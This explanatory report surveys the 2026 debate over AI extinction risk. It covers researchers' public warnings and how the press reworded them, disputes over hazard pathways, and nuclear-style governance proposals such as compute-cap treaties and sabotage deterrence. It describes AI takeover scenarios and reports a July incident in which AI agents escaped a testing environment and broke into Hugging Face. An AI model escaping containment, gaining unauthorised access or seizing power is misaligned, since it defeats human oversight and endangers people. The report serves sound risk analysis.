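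People might also resist long before their position became hopeless. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the attacks on threshing machines two decades later. He expects fear of AI to provoke organised opposition, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist.

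His historical examples are too weak for his argument, since he admits that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues had also argued that automated surveillance and policing would make future revolts harder. Resistance could also lead to a destructive war.

Jedlička's better argument is that countries differ. He thinks the European Union may be better placed to cushion job losses, and that China's Communist Party can control how AI is used. Different policies make it less likely that every society will follow the same path. This matters especially for extinction, because if a few countries held out, humanity could still lose most of its influence but would not be extinct. Competition weakens his argument, because countries that restrict AI might become too poor or too weak to protect themselves from those that don't.

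Sienicki and Sienicki, in an October 2026 preprint, require a separate argument for each step to extinction. Kulveit's group argues in detail that people could lose influence and in less detail that they could lose access to food, but says very little about why nobody would survive. By that standard, gradual disempowerment is much better supported as an existential risk than as an extinction risk.

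Kasirzadeh faces a similar difficulty one step earlier. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains well how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and it gives little reason to expect the deaths of people who depend least on global trade. Her scenario would be an existential catastrophe if recovery were impossible, but she mostly asserts that it could be, with little argument.

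### One pathogen in both schemes

Intention and speed are separate questions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper, treats intent and linearity as different dimensions of a risk and classes gradual loss of control as unintentional. A gradual pathway is most naturally unintentional, but a ruling group could also automate its army and economy over many years to make everyone else powerless.

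A pathogen released by a company is harder to classify. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about institutions, robotics companies become able to mine, manufacture and defend themselves without outside help. Legislatures can't agree on how to regulate them, and many employees become more loyal to their company than to their country. After one company launches an unauthorised attack on a foreign power, its own government responds with force, and fighting spreads to other companies. Another company has secretly used its robots to build laboratory equipment and develop biological weapons. It releases pathogens worldwide by drone and tries to bargain with its private vaccine, but this fails and most humans die within months.

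Classified by intention, this is omnicide by an institution. The company may have preferred a settlement to killing everyone, but it chose to spread a lethal disease, so the omnicide counts as intentional under the rule about transferred intent. Small changes to the story would change the category. An accidental leak would make the omnicide unintentional, and an employee who released the pathogen alone would make it the work of an individual. If the company's AI system had released the pathogen against everyone's wishes, the AI would be the culprit.

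The release looks decisive by speed, since most people die within months. But Kasirzadeh defines her decisive hypothesis in terms of superintelligence, and in this scenario people make the decision and the AI systems follow their instructions. The years of weak government and growing corporate power fit her accumulative hypothesis better, and her scenario for 2040 includes private laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens. The fit is still imperfect, because her trigger is a modest shock that destroys an already fragile society, whereas a pathogen able to kill most people would devastate a resilient one too.

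Neither classification determines whether the release would cause extinction. It could be an omnicide without being an extinction, because the company made its vaccine to protect its own employees. If the vaccine worked and the company employed a few thousand people, about as many would survive as RAND's Vermeer thought could eventually revive the species.

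## The public dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his posts at length. Coxon had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that, before the decade is out, it "could kill us all".

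The posts drew more than 100 million views. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and that the difference this time was the larger audience. Over the following days, other researchers, including two at Anthropic, made their own statements. Newspapers often treated the posts and statements as one warning, although they make different claims about what would happen, when, and under what conditions.

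### What the four researchers said

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* shows that he was writing in a personal capacity. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) also quotes Marks's view that this could happen in the next few years.

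Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, made a more limited claim. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it "without more robust alignment", and added, "If that happens then most people could die" (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*).

| Speaker | Outcome | Stated condition | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
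| Coxon | AI kills "us all" | None | By the end of the decade | None |
| Hubinger | AI kills "all humans" | None | The next decade | Over 10% |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | None | The next few years | None |
| Christiano | Permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | People build superintelligence without better alignment | None | He expects the loss of control but gives no figure for the deaths |

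Coxon's period, to the end of the decade, was about four years, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger also said that current models are not an extinction threat, so he probably expects less than an even share of the risk in the early years.

Christiano's condition makes his statement hard to compare with Hubinger's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that its alignment is inadequate, an 80% chance that people then lose control, and a 50% chance that everyone dies as a result. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 10%. Christiano's statement covers only the last two steps, and for the final one it refers to "most people" instead of everyone. Someone could agree with it and still put the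 overall risk close to zero, either because they don't expect superintelligence soon or because they expect researchers to solve alignment first.

Marks's parenthesis resembles the wording of the AI Impacts surveys, which joined extinction and permanent disempowerment with an "or". His phrase "could cause" is also broader than "AI could kill all humans", which suggests that AI does the killing, because it can include a terrorist using AI as a tool.

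Coxon described more than one outcome. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, since the worst they could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. He told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". International Business Times describes this as a shorter timeline, but he was also describing a different event from extinction, since things could be out of control in 2027 without everyone being dead by 2030.

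### How reports changed the statements

Some of the changes were harmless. International Business Times put "by 2030" in its headline where Coxon had written "by the end of the decade". But NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) said Coxon had claimed that AI could threaten humanity "within a decade", which is close to Hubinger's timeframe and more than twice as long as Coxon's own.

Coxon's best-known sentence is about what other people believe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* presented it in the headline as his own prediction, and reported that the people building AI were "aware" that it could end humanity, which implies that the claim is true. Another article in Fortune (2026) weakened the sentence by changing "the people building AI" to "some" of them and "kill us all" to "threaten human life". The first change may be an improvement, because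 Coxon could not speak for everyone in the industry. The second removes the reference to extinction, because something can threaten human life without threatening extinction, as seasonal influenza does.

Press reports also changed Hubinger's number. Axios reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, which could mean one in a billion or one in ten. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* said that some experts "privately fear" a double-digit risk, although Hubinger had published his estimate under his own name. In October, Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* joined parts of two of his sentences into one quotation. This barely changed his meaning, but the article also said that AI researchers project that their products "will" kill people in large numbers. Hubinger's estimate allows for a nearly 90% chance that AI will not kill everyone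 in the next ten years.

Newport's own headline turned a warning into a threat. It also replaced all humans with "billions", a death toll that would leave survivors.

Much of the commentary was about motive. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a price that could value it at $2 trillion, and saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called AI extinction a story that the industry had imposed. This suspicion was harder to apply to Coxon, because he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hubinger and Marks still worked there. Their motives affect how far to trust their estimates but don't change what the estimates are about.

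### Newport's unsupervised agents

The four statements name a technology but no pathway, and their critics disagreed about whether that was enough. A ban on superintelligence, like the one Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed, makes sense if the technology is the danger, but if the danger lies in particular pathways, a government might do better to focus on laboratories or missile silos.

Newport thought "AI" was too broad a name for the technology. Many AI systems, including those that play board games, predict the shapes of proteins or drive cars, have little to do with large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind Claude and ChatGPT. He argued that people are worried about one kind of LLM-powered agent.

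In such an agent, an ordinary computer program sends the LLM a description of a goal and the current situation, and asks what to do next. The program carries out the suggestion, updates its description of the situation and asks again. Millions of software developers use agents like this to write code. Newport's dangerous kind has four more properties:

- It has tools and information for hacking.
- Its developers have removed the restrictions that make the LLM refuse dangerous requests.
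- It has few or no checks on which actions the program will carry out.
- It runs for long periods, sometimes days, with no human supervision and with instructions never to give up.

He called these "long-horizon, dangerously equipped unsupervised LLM-powered agents" and wanted companies to stop racing to make them more powerful. He thought stopping would cost them almost no revenue, because most customers have no use for such agents.

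Newport's definition is more practical than "AI" because someone could inspect a system and check for each of the four properties. These properties describe how a company sets up and runs a model, so a law could forbid combining them while still allowing ordinary coding agents. The definition still needs thresholds, however. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, praised Newport's precision but asked how long the horizon had to be and how dangerous the equipment had to be.

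Newport probably misidentified what Hubinger was talking about, though. He guessed that Hubinger meant the kind of agent involved in that summer's hacking incidents, such as the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Hubinger had said that current models could not cause extinction. A day later, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), Newport himself wrote that the Anthropic employees had superintelligent systems in mind. He believes that nobody knows how to build such systems and that LLM companies will not get there by making their models bigger. The harm he expects from unsupervised agents is "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

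Newport therefore defines the hazard in a lesser disaster narrowly, and the definition would also miss some routes to a greater one. Researchers at Stanford University had recently used an AI model of genetic sequences to design 16 new viruses, which a mail-order laboratory then made. That model had no hacking tools and didn't need to run unsupervised for days.

### Benthall's case that the virus is the hazard

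Benthall, who develops software for simulating how people, firms, states and AI agents interact, went further than Newport. He started from a formula that risk analysts use:

R = H × E × V

H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value exposed to it, and V is the vulnerability, meaning how much of that value the hazard would destroy. Benthall introduces risk as the probability of a loss, but the product of the three is strictly an expected loss.

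The exposure from extinction is every human life from the date of the disaster until the Sun burns out. Benthall was less sure about Marks's "similarly bad outcomes" and asked what would qualify. Bostrom and Ord could cite a permanent dystopia, but that example doesn't work for someone who counts only deaths.

Benthall's main objection is that the hazard in these scenarios is something other than AI. In the usual pandemic story, AI makes it cheaper to design a "supervirus" that kills everyone. The hazard is then the virus, and AI contributes only indirectly, by making the virus more likely. Similarly, if AI agents set off nuclear weapons, the hazard is the weapons. Whether such a virus is possible, or whether a nuclear war would leave survivors, is a question for virologists and physicists. Benthall found it odd that the warnings caused alarm about AI instead of about neglected epidemiology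 or nuclear disarmament.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, similarly complained that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields it would come from. RAND's researchers had tried to fill that gap by examining each hazard in turn.

Benthall then argued that AI might only hasten the invention of a supervirus. The pandemic story assumes that such a virus is possible. If AI helps somebody invent one at time *t*, then without AI somebody might invent it at *t* + 1, "for some value of *1*". He concluded that people who fear superviruses should urgently want strong global public health institutions, and liability rules that discourage anyone from making such viruses, with or without AI agents. He supports regulating AI, so his complaint is about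 where the attention goes.

One step in this argument is weaker than it looks, because a supervirus may be possible without being inevitable. Perhaps only a few dozen experts could make one unaided, and none of them ever would. If AI gives millions of people the same ability, it may cause a pandemic that would otherwise never have happened. The length of the delay also matters. Six months would hardly help, but several centuries would give people time to develop vaccines, build shelters or settle other planets.

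### One pandemic, three figures

Three people who agree on every fact can report different risks "from AI". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills everyone is 1 in 1,000 each year without AI and 4 in 1,000 with it, and that once AI is common, anyone who engineers a pathogen uses AI at some stage.

| What the speaker counts | Yearly risk "from AI" |
|---|---|
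| Every such pandemic in which AI played a part | 4 in 1,000 |
| The increase that AI causes | 3 in 1,000 |
| Only cases in which AI itself is the hazard | 0 |

Benthall's way of counting gives the zero, and the 3 measures AI as a risk factor in Ord's sense. The 4 reflects a view similar to that of experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey who thought AI was becoming part of every route to catastrophe.

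With the same numbers, "only bringing the date forward" can mean that AI brings the expected date of the pandemic forward by 750 years. The average wait is 1,000 years at a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, and 250 years at 4 in 1,000. Over a single century, AI has raised the chance of extinction from about 10% to about 33%.

The choice of figure doesn't determine the best remedy. If a vaccine programme stopped half of these pandemics from killing everyone, it would reduce the yearly risk from 4 to 2 in 1,000, whether or not AI had helped to make the virus. Benthall is right that public health would help, but a measure that cancelled AI's contribution would help more, reducing the risk to 1 in 1,000. The two together would reduce it to 0.5. A minister who heard only that the risk from AI was zero might never ask about reducing AI's contribution.

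### Several hazards at once, and an attacker that can choose

Doctors attribute deaths to smoking even when the direct cause is a tumour or a blocked artery, because smoking raises the rate of many diseases and quitting lowers all of them. The same reasoning supports naming AI as a cause of extinction risk. Axios lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure among the things that AI could make easier. If AI added 3 in 1,000 to the yearly risk of extinction through a pandemic and 1 in 1,000 through each of two other hazards, specialists in each hazard would see only their own part, and only someone looking at AI would see the total of 5 in 1,000.

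A common cause can also make disasters coincide. RAND's researchers thought a pathogen and nuclear weapons might together cause human extinction, though neither could alone. A technology that made both easier to use would make that combination more likely.

The comparison with smoking has limits. Decades of medical records show how much smoking raises the risk of each disease, while nobody has comparable evidence about AI and extinction. Smoking also has few benefits to set against the harm. Still, if AI significantly increases several hazards, the comparison answers Benthall's puzzle about why people worry about AI as well as viruses.

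Another reply is that an AI acting for itself is not a tool. Benthall describes a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that anyone curious about life below "the apex intelligence" should "go ask a chicken", and argued that AI would dominate humanity because of its own survival instinct.

Benthall answered that being dominated is a different loss from being killed. The example of chickens supports this distinction, since people dominate chickens, yet chickens far outnumber people. He also thought social scientists could study how past attempts to dominate people had fared. An AI would need energy and components, which people could sabotage, and somebody would have to pay to keep it running.

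These are sensible questions, but Hinton's argument raises a problem for Benthall's formula that Benthall does not discuss. The formula works best for hazards that don't respond to defences, such as earthquakes, but an attacker can see which defences are strong and use a different method. If an AI were trying to kill everyone and good public health had made a pandemic useless to it, the risk would fall by less than the pandemic's share, because the AI could try something else. Even if a virus would be the direct cause of the deaths, preventing it would leave the AI in place.

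Whether this reply applies depends on who chooses the method. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* reports that many AI researchers worry less about AI agents deciding to end humanity than about people or states using AI to destroy their enemies. These people and states can also change methods, but public health and disarmament would at least remove their most dangerous options.

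Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton, who has written a history of people refusing technology, told NPR that talk of rogue AI diverts attention from the companies. He argued that someone built the agent and that the company created the conditions in which it could go rogue. On this view, even an AI that acted for itself would not be the whole cause. An investigator could trace one death to a virus, the AI that released it and the company that built the AI, so blaming the company would not rule out the AI as a cause.

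### Walsh's five scenarios

Unlike the four researchers, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote about pathways. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* he ranked five scenarios from vaguest to most precise, which he thought was also roughly the order from least to most probable.

| Scenario | What AI does | Why Walsh is not more worried |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unknowable | Something that people are not intelligent enough to foresee | Superintelligence may be some distance away |
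| 2. Paperclips | Turns all matter, including people, into paperclips, because its designers told it to maximise production | Courts, planning rules and protesters would obstruct it |
| 3. Bioweapons | Makes and releases a virus | Viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly |
| 4. Nuclear war | Gets into the chain of command, or gives armed forces false intelligence | Stockpiles have shrunk and might kill about half of humanity |
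| 5. Other humans | Destroys jobs, spreads misinformation and divides societies until they break | He gives no reason |

AI does less of the killing further down the list. It acts alone in the first two scenarios, but in the fifth it "might precipitate" a collapse that people carry out themselves. If Walsh's order is right, the most likely scenario is the one Benthall would be least willing to call extinction "from AI".

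The list also mixes extinction with catastrophes that people would survive. A war that killed half of humanity would leave about four billion people alive, so the fourth scenario, as Walsh describes it, does not answer the question in his title. In the fifth, he says that society would gradually lose the ability to support human life "at any scale". That would be extinction, but he doesn't explain why small farming communities would fail along with the cities.

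Walsh ranks the vaguest scenario as the least probable, which is odd because adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable. "AI kills everyone somehow" includes "AI kills everyone with a virus", so it must be at least as probable. Walsh's order makes sense only if his first scenario means methods that are missing from the rest of the list. Its probability then depends on how much the list leaves out, which is hard to judge from the list itself.

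### Losing to a stronger player

Walsh found the appeal to unknowable methods "annoying". Those who make it say only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do, and that asking a person to do so is like asking a dog to imagine thermonuclear war. Walsh called this a catch-22, since a failure to describe the danger can never count as evidence against it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a better version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A beginner playing against the best chess program can expect to lose, even though she can't predict its moves. If she could predict them all, she would be as good as the program. In the same way, they argue, people can expect to lose to a superintelligence whose goals conflict with theirs, even if nobody can say how.

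This answers part of Walsh's complaint by showing that a confident prediction doesn't always need a scenario. His specific reply, that superintelligence may be some distance away, is about timing and doesn't address who would win a contest with it.

But the beginner has evidence that people lack about superintelligence. She knows the program's record over thousands of games played under the same rules. Coxon pointed to rapid progress in hacking, research and acquiring resources, which is evidence that AI is becoming a stronger opponent but isn't a record of contests for control of the world.

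Walsh's objection that the paperclip scenario confuses intelligence with power is a stronger objection to the chess argument. Chess players start with equal forces, whereas an AI would start in a world where people own the power stations and command the police. A grandmaster who started with only a king and pawns would probably lose to a decent club player. Nobody knows how large a superintelligence's handicap would be or how long it would last, and companies could reduce it by giving AI systems money, robots and authority.

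The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related objection, arguing that intelligence is not a quantity of power, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. A chess player sees the whole board, but an AI planning to defeat humanity would have to find out many things first, and its experiments might reveal its plan. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will eventually surpass people. This is a reasonable argument that AI will become more intelligent than people, but it doesn't show how much such an AI could do from a weak position.

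The chess argument also leaves open whether everyone would die if people lost to a superintelligence. Even if the argument succeeds completely, it shows only that people would lose control. Christiano treated the two outcomes separately when he wrote that people would permanently lose control and that "most people could die" if they did.

Coxon admitted on X that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, because "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told Gulf News that the arguments for extinction "just don't really hold water" and called them science fiction. Coxon's difficulty is weak evidence either way, because one would expect it if Yudkowsky and Soares are right and also if no workable scenario exists.

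How much the missing scenario matters depends on which danger he means. It is excusable for a superintelligence with its own goals, and listeners still learn something useful from the name of the technology alone. It is not excusable for misuse, because a terrorist with an AI assistant is not a vastly superior player, and a virus has to infect and kill people by mechanisms that biologists can study. Anyone who includes such cases in "extinction risk from AI" needs to describe the pathway.

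### A newcomer weighs the arguments

In October, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) for readers who, like him, had only recently begun to think about the question. Jacob Tsimerman, who co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicides, had asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had always been more worried about climate change, but he had also thought about it far more.

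He sorts the arguments into layers. The first contains the objections that occur to people straight away, the second the usual replies, the third the replies to those, and so on. He decided that his own objections had all come from the first layer. In January 2025 he had discussed the subject with Yudkowsky for three hours, in a recorded conversation that was never released. He mainly argued then that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. The usual reply is that a chess program has no desires in the human sense and still plays to win.

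The layers are a useful warning against dismissing a subject too quickly, but an argument isn't correct just because it comes later in an exchange. Walsh's point about planning permission sounds like a first-layer objection, but it raises the question of how an intelligent system would acquire power, which still stands after several rounds of replies. Gowers did not claim to have reached a conclusion, and said he was far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

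He had planned to focus the essay on Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy of pathways. While he was writing it, another mathematician gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a conference dinner. He read it within 24 hours and decided to respond mainly to its argument about a technology instead.

Gowers defined his terms more carefully than most people in the dispute. "X-risk" is usually short for existential risk, but he told readers that he would use it only for the risk that AI causes human extinction. He relied on that definition when he explained why mathematicians should get involved. He calculated that if they could reduce the probability by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. With Marks's wording, the same reduction might save no lives, because everyone could survive a "similarly bad" outcome.

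## The comparison with nuclear risk

Benthall thought that people who feared an AI-triggered nuclear war should worry about the weapons. Others look to nuclear policy for ways to control AI itself, and they have borrowed very different parts of it. They can do so because "nuclear risk" covers several dangers. A reactor can melt down, more countries can acquire nuclear weapons, and countries that already have them can go to war. Governments deal with each danger through separate institutions, whose rules apply to different things.

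### Accidents, spread and war

National regulators have the main responsibility for preventing reactor accidents, and both national and international rules apply to specific facilities. In the United States, operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a nuclear power plant, and the commission can order an unsafe plant to shut down. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, adds mild international pressure. Its members report on their civil nuclear power plants and question one another about the reports, but the convention provides for no inspectors or penalties.

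A separate convention covers accidents that have already begun. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments agreed to notify one another when a radioactive release might cross a border and endanger people on the other side.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them promise not to acquire them, and the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand any over. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the first promise by tracking the plutonium and uranium from which a country could make a bomb.

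The rules about war are more varied. Some limit stockpiles. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Test bans cover setting off nuclear explosions, and hotlines are meant for crises. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

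### How the IAEA counts plutonium and uranium

The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. A country that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares all its nuclear material. The operator of each plant then keeps accounts, measuring what comes in and what goes out. At intervals the operator also measures everything on the site and compares the result with the books. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

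MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 210 kg left. If the staff find 209 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kg. A thief may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. IAEA inspectors check the operator's figures by counting containers, weighing them, measuring their radiation and taking samples. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved the material.

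The inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. They use a "significant quantity", which the agency's glossary defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reprints the definition and gives the current value for plutonium as 8 kg. The missing kilogram in the example is therefore an eighth of a significant quantity.

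For uranium, the significant quantity is set by the weight of uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible. It is 25 kg if the uranium is highly enriched, meaning that at least 20% is uranium-235, and 75 kg if the uranium is less enriched, since a country would have to process that uranium further before it could make a weapon. Fuel for a power station might be 4% uranium-235, so 1,875 kg of uranium would contain 75 kg of the isotope.

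The significant quantity is larger than the amount a skilled bomb-maker would need, because it allows for losses during manufacture. Measurement alone may not reveal that this much material is missing. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% would be unsure about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is one reason inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

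Eight kilograms of plutonium is a significant quantity whether a dictator takes it to build a deterrent or terrorists steal it, so the agency doesn't need to predict who would use a bomb, or against whom, to do its work.

But the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, accept safeguards under voluntary agreements. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency could conclude only that material in "selected facilities" in those countries had remained in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allowed.

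### OpenAI's inspectors

On 22 May 2023, eight days before the one-sentence statement, Sam Altman and two colleagues called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They proposed an international authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing resources. It would inspect systems, test them against safety standards, require audits, and restrict deployment. They wanted it to focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

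Most of the powers OpenAI described belong to national nuclear regulators, so its proposal is closer to an international version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission than to a safeguards inspectorate. Safeguards inspectors look for material that someone has diverted from peaceful use, while national regulators decide whether a reactor is safe enough to run. If a superintelligence escaped its makers' control during ordinary research, the peaceful work itself would have led to the disaster, without anyone diverting the system to another use.

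Regulators license nuclear reactors because they believe that a well-run reactor is acceptable. OpenAI similarly assumed that somebody could build a superintelligence safely, although it called the method an open research question. It considered the technology dangerous above a threshold, whatever the pathway, but wanted to permit it under supervision. It also wanted to exempt weaker models from licences and audits, so its plan, like the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, did not cover the misuse of weaker systems.

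### A treaty against superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, don't believe anyone knows how to build a superintelligence safely. In November 2025 four of them published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They modelled its preamble on that of the NPT, but it refers to "the deaths of all people" instead of the devastation of nuclear war. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also drew on the NPT, along with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

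The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition doesn't mention the system's goals, so an obedient system with that ability would count. It connects the technology to extinction more directly than any other definition in the debate, but an inspector couldn't use it because nobody could safely test whether a system qualified.

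The draft therefore sets limits on things that inspectors can measure. It counts the arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training a model:

- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Further training of models that predate the treaty would be illegal above 10²³ operations.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

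The last limit helps enforce the first. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. At half that speed, they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is too slow for anyone racing to build superintelligence. But they could reach 10²² operations in about two weeks, so a small group could quite easily train a model that required approval without getting it.

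The 10²⁴ limit works like the significant quantity. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the treaty presumes that the aim is superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. But the number has much weaker support. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs because governments have built and tested bombs. The MIRI researchers admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous system, and they call their figures best guesses. They set the limit low on purpose. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit.

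The MIRI researchers also ask more of their treaty than the NPT has achieved. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and acquired weapons, and North Korea did so after leaving. Most governments still seem to find the NPT worthwhile, because four more nuclear powers are better than forty. The MIRI researchers think that a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, so their treaty has to stop every attempt to build one. Their draft would therefore let members go beyond sanctions, if necessary, and disrupt a project in a country that had never signed.

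The draft bans a technology mainly because of one pathway, in which a system permanently disempowers people and then kills them, deliberately or as a side effect. The researchers consider this a greater danger than AI-assisted bioterrorism or war, which they think humanity would probably survive. A ban would also reduce other risks, so they hope people who don't share their main fear will support it.

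### Deterrence by sabotage

Deterrence, unlike a treaty, doesn't need governments to cooperate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that powerful states will disable any rival AI project that threatens them. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

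The names are similar, but the threats work differently. Mutual assured destruction deters a country that already has weapons from using them, because its victim would retaliate. In the AI version, a country attacks before its rival has the dangerous system. Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor is a closer precedent than the nuclear standoff.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say a state would fear that a rival might lose control of its AI, or keep control of it and become overwhelmingly powerful. They say either outcome would threaten "survival", but the word means something different in each case. An uncontrolled AI might kill everyone, including the people who built it. A controlled one would threaten the survival of the other state, whose citizens might live on under foreign domination. Either threat would give a government a motive for sabotage, so deterrence could work without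 agreement on whether the danger was extinction.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours international cooperation over an AI race, sees a benefit in this kind of deterrence, because each side has less reason to rush if both expect sabotage. But the paper doubts that deterrence could do more than slow AI down, and it warns of military escalation. If companies protected their data centres well enough to stop cyberattacks, a state that still wanted to disable a rival's project might have to fire missiles at it, and the exchange could turn nuclear. An attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe could then cause a nuclear war, which was also on the 2023 list.

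### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared it in its headline to a nuclear hotline and reprinted both governments' statements. The American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The American text covers systems already in use, though a reader who knew the term only from OpenAI or MIRI would think it was about a hypothetical machine.

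Neither text defines an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on what might trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said that both leaders should be told quickly about a threat to nuclear command systems.

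All of these events fall far short of extinction. They are also much vaguer than the triggers in the nuclear agreements, which refer to radiation crossing a border or the possible detonation of a weapon. Triolo pointed out that before either government could warn the other, it would need to require its own companies to report incidents to it.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

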